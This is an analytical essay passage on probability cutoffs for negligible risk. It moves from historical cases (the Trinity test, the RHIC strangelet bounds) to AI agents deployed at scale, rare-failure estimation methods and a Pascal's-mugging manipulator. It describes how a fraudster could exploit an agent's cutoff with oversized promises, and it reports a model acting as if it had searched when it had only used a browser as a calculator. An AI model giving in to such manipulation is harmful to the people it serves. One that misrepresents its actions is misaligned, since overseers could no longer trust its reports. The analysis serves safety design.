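Whether the probability is counted over one person or a group matters to people who give money to prevent disasters. Using deliberately cautious figures, Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. On the same figures, a $10,000 share of that spending would reduce it by 1 in 10 billion. Borel's cutoff of one in a million would exclude the donor's share but not the whole programme. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* discusses three objections based on ignoring small probabilities, and Kosonen thinks the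 strongest is that one person has only a small chance of making a difference. She replies that this objection fails if people may count the probability over the group, and that if they may not, cutoffs lead to disasters like the asteroid.

The reason for having a cutoff determines what the probability should be counted over. Monton's reason is that a person has only one life in which gains can average out, so the count should include all the gambles in that life. Borel used his cutoff to predict that an event would not happen, so his count has to include everyone the prediction covers. An agency that uses a cutoff to save effort should count all the cases it screens.

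Evidence about who controls what can settle some of the remaining disputes. If the operators all follow one manual, its author decides for 100,000 systems and has a 99% chance of success. If they decide independently, each controls only a 1 in 20,000 chance. Cryptographers and aircraft designers have little trouble here because they control the whole design and can divide a total risk among its parts. Buffon's and Condorcet's cutoffs fail because neither gave a reason for choosing a day or a week. Monton's cutoff still works in practice because it would take about 10^15 separate attempts to make an event that improbable likely, and few real groups could make that many.

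### Lowering the cutoff as the stakes rise

A seat belt is worth wearing partly because death is so much worse than the trouble of fastening it. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use this example to argue that acting on a one-in-a-million chance need not be fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that fastening a belt takes almost no effort. It contrasts this with spending $100 million on a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10^14 future lives, when the same money could certainly save 100,000 people now. The lives given up are then a billionth of the lives that might be saved, and the essay doubts that fastening a belt is even a billionth as bad as dying. But if dying means losing fifty years of life, a billionth of that is about 1.6 seconds, roughly the time it takes to fasten a belt.

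If the size of the loss matters, the cutoff could fall as the loss grows. Let p be the probability of a disaster and L the number of people it would kill, and suppose the cutoff for a single death is c. Lowering the cutoff in proportion to L means ignoring the disaster when

p < c/L, which is the same as pL < c

Since pL is the expected number of deaths, this rule sets a cutoff for expected loss. It no longer sets a minimum probability, because a disaster of any probability counts if it would kill enough people.

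A compromise is to lower the cutoff more slowly, for example to c/√L. The agent may then ignore up to c√L expected deaths, a number that grows with the disaster. With c set at Buffon's 1 in 10,000, these are the largest expected losses that each rule ignores:

| Deaths if the disaster happens | Fixed cutoff | Cutoff of c/√L | Cutoff of c/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
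| 8 billion | 800,000 | 9 | 0.0001 |

The compromise also fails to protect Pascal from the mugger once the promised prize is large enough. Suppose he applies it to gains, with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 for one happy day. At a credence of 10^-16, he can refuse 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, but he must take the offer seriously once the mugger promises more than 10^24. Any cutoff that approaches zero as the prize grows has this weakness. A cutoff that stops falling protects Pascal, but it also lets him ignore expected losses of any size if the disaster is large and improbable enough. Beckstead and Thomas describe this as a choice between recklessness and timidity.

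### Three in a million

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had told her he would have stopped the test if the probability of this catastrophe had been above three in a million. The calculations supposedly gave slightly less (Adrian Kent, 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*).

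There are good reasons to doubt the figure of three in a million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who analysed the danger at Los Alamos, argued from established physics that the reaction could not sustain itself. They admitted a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way, but gave no figure from which anyone could calculate it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work there, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made up the three-in-a-million figure "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists had found ignition "incredibly impossible".

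Later accounts disagree on what Buck wrote. Nautilus also gives the limit as three in a million, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Borel's human cutoff lies between the two. Scientific American also quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting either risk. Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number, because Compton never corrected her account.

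Experts at the test could misjudge the bomb's yield. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the chemist George Kistiakowsky watched from an open mound five miles away because he expected an explosion of about 1 kiloton, but the actual yield was 18.6 kilotons.

The reported limit is a useful example, whatever Compton actually said. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Buffon's, Daniel Bernoulli's and Condorcet's cutoffs would all treat that risk as zero. Someone using Buffon's cutoff would therefore have needed only some benefit, however small, to approve the bomb test. Someone who weighed the risk would have needed a stronger reason, such as a belief that the bomb would shorten the war and save more than 7,000 lives.

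### The collider bounds

Kent mainly criticized reassurances about the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it might create a negatively charged strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that would attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and eventually consume the Earth.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for signs of such a disaster in space, where heavy nuclei also collide. Any strangelets produced there would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. From this they concluded that a collision at RHIC has less than a 10^-19 chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the yearly risk is below 2 × 10^-9,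 and they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

That conclusion does not follow. If the yearly risk is at Dar and colleagues' limit, the formula for repeated occasions gives a 63% chance of disaster within 500 million years. They had shown at most that an early disaster was unlikely.

A panel of four physicists used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. The limits they obtained depend on how strangelets would form and survive. Kent multiplied the limits for RHIC's planned ten-year run by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

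| Basis of the limit | Probability of disaster below | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10^-5 | 60,000 |

Kent thought that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, which is the expected number of deaths from a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone. If people are averse to risk, that chance is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. According to *New Scientist*, De Rújula replied that multiplying the probability by the world's population was "absurd". But without some calculation that takes the number of deaths into account, he would have had to treat a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing one person as no better than the same chance of killing everyone.

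The limits from the Moon are also weaker than they look. The physicists set them at the point where cosmic rays should have produced one dangerous strangelet on the Moon so far. Kent points out that the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. To be 95% confident, they would need limits three times higher, which raises the most cautious figure to 180,000 expected deaths.

An early version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, described limits of up to 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The panel removed the phrase after Kent's criticism. In the revised version, they decline to say what limit would be acceptable or to weigh the probability against the severity of the disaster, and rely instead on physical arguments that dangerous strangelets cannot form. Kent did not dispute those arguments, and he stressed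 that the true risk may be zero. He objected to the claim that the numerical limits were reassuring by themselves.

### Kent's limits and the replies to them

Kent proposed three upper limits of his own on the probability of disaster, each stricter than the last. The first keeps the expected number of deaths below one, which requires a probability well below 1.6 × 10^-10. The second is based on British radioactive waste policy, which ruled out a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. Scaling that limit in proportion to 6 billion people gives about 10^-15 a year.

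The lowest figure includes future generations. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each lives 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, the disaster would prevent 10^17 lives. Kent's limit then falls to 10^-22 a year.

Bostrom and Tegmark's later estimate for such disasters, below 10^-12 a year, corresponds to less than 0.06 expected deaths over RHIC's ten years. This bound satisfies Kent's mildest limit but misses the other two by factors of a thousand and ten billion. No calculation is likely to show convincingly that a risk is as low as 10^-22, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "far from negligible" when the whole planet is at risk.

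Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed comparing the risk with that of a large asteroid impact, which might cause human extinction with a probability of about 10^-9 a year. On this view, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller, or much smaller, than the natural one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned similarly when it allowed reactors to add 0.1% to existing risks. Kent answers that the fact that everyone alive will die within about 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. He adds that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so they do not simply have to accept even the natural risk.

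A better reply is that Kent leaves out the benefits. He concedes that physics research may have a chance greater than 10^-15 of leading to a discovery that saves very many lives. That could make the risk worth taking, but it would not make the risk negligible, as the original reassurances claimed it was.

Whether higher stakes should lower the cutoff depends on whether a larger loss is always proportionally worse. Kent assumes that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. Someone with a bounded utility function can deny this. If no disaster could be worse than a million deaths, the limit from exploding stars would amount to an expected loss of only 0.02 deaths. Few people would accept so low a bound, but with any bound there is a level below which the cutoff need not fall, however large the stakes. To test one's view of future generations, Kent suggests asking whether killing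 everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Those who say no have no reason to set the cutoff below 10^-15.

If losses count in proportion to their size, the proposals that limit expected loss remain acceptable, including a screening rule based on expected deaths. Aviation's severity classes remain at least partly acceptable, since they set a lower limit for worse accidents. Buffon's, Condorcet's and Borel's human cutoffs are unacceptable, because applying any of them would mean ignoring the 120 expected deaths at RHIC. Monton's cutoff is harder to judge. For a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people now alive, applying it means ignoring at most 0.000004 expected deaths, but if Kent's 10^17 future lives count as well, the maximum rises to 50.

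## Setting a value for an AI system

A designer who gives an AI agent a cutoff chooses a number that every copy of the agent will use in every decision. Someone who drives twice a day for 80 years makes 58,400 journeys. A widely used AI system can make that many decisions in three seconds. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per decision, which each person could sensibly ignore, may happen to some user about once a minute.

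### How many ignored events a year

If an AI system made ten decisions a week for each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, it would make about 6 × 10^11 decisions a year. The figure of ten is a guess, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that language models process billions of queries a day, which gives a similar total.

Assume also that in each decision the system ignores one harmful possibility whose probability is just below its cutoff. The table shows how many of these ignored events would happen in an average year.

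| Cutoff | Source of the number | Ignored events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | 60 million |
| 10^-6 | Borel's human scale | 600,000 |
| 10^-10 | Razdan's example for AI agents | 60 |
| 1.6 × 10^-12 | A budget of one event a year | 1 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton | 0.0003 |

The fourth row uses the aircraft designers' method of dividing a probability budget among the occasions, and its result depends heavily on the assumptions. The cutoff could be higher, because most possibilities that a system ignores will be far less probable than the cutoff. But a single decision can involve many remote possibilities, and if the system ignores a thousand each time, the cutoff falls to 1.6 × 10^-15. The designer also has to decide what kind of event the budget covers, since one wasted afternoon a year among 1.2 billion users is negligible but one gas explosion a year may be too many.

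The averages in the table are the same whether or not the events are independent, but the timing of the events is not. If the events are independent and the budget is one a year, the chance of at least one in any year is 63%. But copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave small models about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems, with different names and numbers. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue golf balls was 2/7. If dangerous mistakes cluster like this, an average of one event a year could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 1,000 events together.

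### The probabilities that language models state

To apply a cutoff of 1.6 × 10^-12, a system has to identify which probabilities are below it. This is easy when it has the underlying probabilities. For a fair coin, the probability of 39 heads in a row is just above the cutoff, and the probability of 40 is just below it. But for most of the dangers a system might ignore, such as a rare side effect or a dishonest stranger, it has no such probabilities to multiply.

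Language models usually give coarse answers when asked for probabilities. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models mostly state confidence levels between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five. The required answer format can also limit precision. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a model must estimate how likely attackers are to succeed at one step of an attack, using the form 0.XX. Two decimal places are enough for that purpose, but the smallest positive answer is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times Borel's human cutoff.

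Words such as "unlikely" are no more precise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models give higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of likelihood, and that larger models do not reliably avoid this. Someone who tells an agent that a danger is very unlikely may therefore convey a higher probability than they intended.

Researchers usually test whether forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models seemed reasonably well calibrated for probabilities below 10%, though they were often overconfident for higher ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covers 1,367 events whose outcomes were known by October 2025. For the stronger models, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed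 frequencies was typically no more than 5 percentage points.

These results are respectable, but they don't show whether forecasts are accurate at probabilities as low as one in a million. If all 1,367 events had a probability of 10^-6, the chance that at least one of them happened would be about 0.1%. Almost certainly none would happen, and the same would be true if the probabilities were 10^-12. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A model that states 10^-12 when the true probability is 10^-6 worsens its expected score by only 10^-12.

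A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a forecaster who assigns each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the candidates. An AI system could likewise assign every remote danger a probability of one in a million and be right on average, yet be unable to identify the dangers that are likely enough to exceed its cutoff.

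Errors in ordinary probabilities can also compound, making the probability of a combined outcome far too small. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, which implied about 54 successes, but it settled only 9. If the outcomes were independent and the estimates correct, the probability of so few successes would be 1.1 × 10^-24. A system that made both assumptions and used Monton's cutoff would have treated the actual result as impossible.

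None of the estimates was below 50%, so the study does not directly test how models judge rare events. But it supports Ord and colleagues' warning that an extreme figure often reflects a mistake in the reasoning behind it. The estimates were useful for ranking, since a solved conjecture had a higher estimate than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A designer could use such a ranking to decide which dangers a system should investigate first, but not to decide which have a probability below 10^-12.

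A language model also assigns a probability to every sentence it might produce, and a designer might hope to use these figures instead. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared them for unlikely and impossible events. In one pair of sentences, a car got a parking ticket from either "the explorer" or "the brake". A brake cannot issue tickets, but the word is closely related to cars. In the hardest comparisons, which were like this one, no model did better than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability. The models lacked the later training that turns them into assistants, and a current assistant would probably answer correctly if asked which event was possible. The experiment shows only that the probability of a sentence is a poor guide to the probability of the event it describes.

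### Estimating how often a model fails

Developers have better methods for the narrower task of estimating how often their own model does something harmful. The simplest is to run the model many times and count the harmful results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000, which is about 20 million times the cutoff of 1.6 × 10^-12.

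Their largest error for one model, GPT-5.4, was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and real use, which they may be able to fix. They also point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. At 6 × 10^11 decisions a year, a failure with that probability per decision would happen about 60,000 times annually.

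Counting soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Kim and colleagues give the approximate number of runs needed to measure a failure rate p with a standard error ε:

n ≈ p/ε²

Measuring a rate of 10^-5 to within 10^-6 takes about 10 million runs. Measuring a rate of 1.6 × 10^-12 with the same relative precision would take about 6 × 10^13 runs, equal to a hundred years of decisions at the rate assumed here. Kim and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by concentrating on inputs that tend to cause failures and then correcting for this choice. If the same reduction were possible for failures this rare, the hundred years would become about eight months. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a 10- to 20-fold reduction from sampling a deliberately unsafe version of a model and making a similar correction.

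Dorman, Gillman and colleagues point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that researchers can also adapt methods for rare events from statistical physics and computational chemistry. One method breaks a tiny probability into a series of larger ones. Six stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give one in a million together, and each stage is common enough to measure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied this to extremely long answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). They started with random prompts, kept those with the longest answers, made small changes to them, and repeated the process. They needed as few as 200 runs, even for large commercial models. But the prompts came from an artificial source, and changing that source changed the results substantially. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how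 often a behaviour occurs in real use. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues apply a similar idea while the model is still writing, by giving more of the runs to openings that seem likely to lead to a harmful answer.

Few of these methods can be checked against a known right answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) had one because it studied how often tiny models produced a particular word or word fragment, which can be counted. Earlier researchers had measured the true probabilities, which were between 10^-9 and 10^-5, using about 4 billion runs for each type of input. Even that many runs produce an event with a probability of 10^-9 only about four times.

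Some methods in this comparison often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs, which has the same effect as a cutoff that nobody chose. Another method tended to overestimate probabilities, especially those of the rarest outputs. It usually did worse than Parulekar and Liu's new method when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but better when they penalized underestimates heavily. The best estimate to act on therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be.

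Jones and colleagues instead measure how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate the trend among the ten most dangerous queries to a larger number of queries. They used 900 queries to forecast the results for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. They report that the method works for increases of up to a thousandfold. Increasing OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations by that factor would give 1.3 billion, which is fewer than the number of decisions assumed here for one day.

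All these researchers study a model's behavior, which they can observe again by rerunning the model. An agent's cutoff would mostly apply to outside events, such as a fire or a fraud, which nobody can rerun a billion times.

### When the budget needs more precision than anyone has

The designer has reasons to move the cutoff in opposite directions. Having many users is a reason to set it near 10^-12 or lower. An agent's limited reliability is a reason to set it no lower than the smallest probability the agent can estimate, which for most subjects is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million at best.

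Even a year without an event would not be enough evidence that its probability is below the cutoff. If an event fails to happen in n independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. After a year of 6 × 10^11 decisions without the event, that limit would be about 5 × 10^-12, which is three times the cutoff. More users would supply evidence faster, but they would also lower the cutoff by the same factor.

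A cautious system could use the highest probability its evidence allows, but then almost nothing would fall below 10^-12 and the cutoff would hardly ever apply. If the system used its best guess instead, whether it ignored a danger would depend on errors much larger than the 21-fold one at OpenAI.

Probabilities that a designer creates are an exception. Suppose an agent accepts a payment order only if it carries a valid digital signature, and a forger's chance with each guess is 2^-128. Even with one forgery attempt in every decision, the chance that one succeeds within a year would be about 2 × 10^-27. A stolen key or a programming mistake is much more likely, so the designer needs to handle those separately.

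Several weak checks can together have a very small chance of missing a danger if they fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss 1 danger in 10,000 would together miss only 1 in 10^12. Razdan's suggestion that a group of agents could use a lower cutoff depends on the same arithmetic. Kim and colleagues had each model answer a problem up to 24 times and took the majority answer. This removed random errors but left the mistakes that the model made consistently, so checks by copies of one model are far from independent.

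A designer can also limit the damage from an agent's mistakes without estimating any tiny probability. An agent that can spend at most $100 a day cannot lose more than that, however badly it misjudges the probability of a fraud.

### Promises just above the cutoff

A cutoff gives the least protection against people who know about it. Razdan describes a manipulator who wants an agent to do something harmful, X, and promises a reward R in return. If p is the agent's credence in the promise, and the harm has a negative utility U(O), the agent calculates

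EU(X) = p × U(R) + U(O)

If the agent assigns probability p to a promise, it complies when the promised reward is more than 1/p times as large as the harm. With a cutoff of 10^-6, it ignores a promise to which it assigns a probability of 1 in 2 million. If it assigns 1 in 500,000, a reward of more than 500,000 times the harm is enough. The manipulator can promise any amount, so he only needs a slightly more credible story to get past the cutoff. He can also try many stories on many copies of the agent, and one success may be enough.

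Lowering the cutoff to protect a large number of users makes this worse. At a cutoff of 1.6 × 10^-12, an agent no longer ignores a promise that it gives a 2 in a trillion chance of being true, and it would accept the harm if the promised reward were more than 500 billion times as large. The formula describes an agent that explicitly maximizes expected utility. Most current AI agents are language models that don't do this calculation, so their weaknesses may be quite different.

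Razdan recommends a bound on the agent's utility as an optional extra, but this arithmetic suggests that the bound matters more than the cutoff. If no outcome can be worth more than 10,000 times the harm of X, then at a credence of 2 in a million the promise is worth at most a fiftieth of the harm. The agent therefore refuses, whatever the manipulator says.

Razdan objects to requiring a bound for three reasons. An agent that values every additional paperclip equally, without limit, is not obviously irrational. A reward might also raise the bound itself, for example by giving the agent a longer life or more computing power. And adopting a bound just to rescue the theory seems ad hoc. These are reasonable objections to a rule for all rational agents, but a designer chooses what one particular machine will value and may choose a bound because it is safer. The designer can also answer the second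 objection by applying the bound to the agent's whole future, including anything it gains from a longer life.

Razdan also recommends having the agent record how often offers turn out to be deceptive and adjust its cutoff accordingly. This would help against careless fraudsters, but a patient one could keep several small promises first, so that the agent lowers its cutoff before a large false one. Someone could also send many obvious frauds to raise the cutoff, which would make the agent ignore real warnings.

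### Three designs compared

Two cases show the differences. In the first, each of 1.2 billion users asks the system about a medicine once a year, and each time there is a 1 in 2 million chance of a fatal interaction that a brief check would prevent. Without the check, about 600 people die a year. Suppose the designer treats a death as 10 million times as bad as the trouble of checking. In the second case, a manipulator promises the agent something enormous in return for an act whose harm is a ten-thousandth of the bound, and the agent assigns the promise a 2 in a million probability of being true.

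| Design | What the designer has to choose | Medicine | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 10^-6, no bound | The cutoff | Skips the check | Accepts |
| One event a year divided by occasions, no bound | The budget and what counts as an occasion | Checks | Accepts |
| Bounded utility, no cutoff | The bound | Checks | Refuses |

The agent with bounded utility checks the medicine because the expected benefit is five times the trouble. In effect, its probability threshold depends on how much it would lose by acting, because it can accept a loss only if the probability of the reward is greater than the loss divided by the bound. Losing a hundred-millionth of the bound can be worthwhile for a 1 in 50 million chance of the reward. Giving away a secret worth a tenth of the bound requires a credence of more than 10%.

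The bound on utility is also a choice, and nobody has derived the right one. But a small mistake in the bound does less damage than a small mistake in a probability cutoff. If a slightly different bound would change the agent's decision, the two options have nearly equal expected utility, so choosing the wrong one loses little expected utility. A slightly different cutoff can change the decision even when the options' expected utilities differ enormously.

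A bound is a serious disadvantage when an agent has to compare disasters. If its utility levels off at the loss of a million lives, it has almost no reason to prefer a disaster that kills a million people to one that kills a billion. A designer could set a higher bound for an agent that plans for pandemics, but this would make the agent easier to manipulate with threats. Designers could reduce this conflict by giving a low bound to any agent that strangers can contact, and leaving decisions about large disasters to people and systems that strangers cannot easily reach.

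### Limits on failure rates

Developers also need to set limits on how often their systems may fail. One standard is "five nines", or 99.999% accuracy, which Kim and colleagues use as a target for measurement. The most reliable models in their study failed a few times in 10,000 on some school problems, well above the 1 in 100,000 that five nines allows. A system that met the standard would make 10 mistakes in a million decisions, or about 6 million in a year of the deployment assumed here. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are, since a wrong dose of medicine can do more harm than a wrong sum.

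OpenAI's similar-looking figure of 0.003% describes what a test could find. Williams and colleagues expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour if it occurred more often than that, but OpenAI might consider a much lower rate intolerable for a dangerous behaviour.

The limit for catastrophes would have to be far stricter. Suppose a government allowed a developer a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing one. Divided equally among 6 × 10^11 decisions, this would allow each decision a probability of about 1.7 × 10^-18, which no test could verify. The developer would have to meet the limit for the system as a whole, with safeguards such as restricted access and independent monitoring.

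A limit on risk, even one that a developer can verify, sets how much risk the developer may accept. It doesn't determine which possibilities an agent should ignore. If a programming agent can finish a job in two equally quick ways that both satisfy the limit, it should still choose the one less likely to delete a customer's files.
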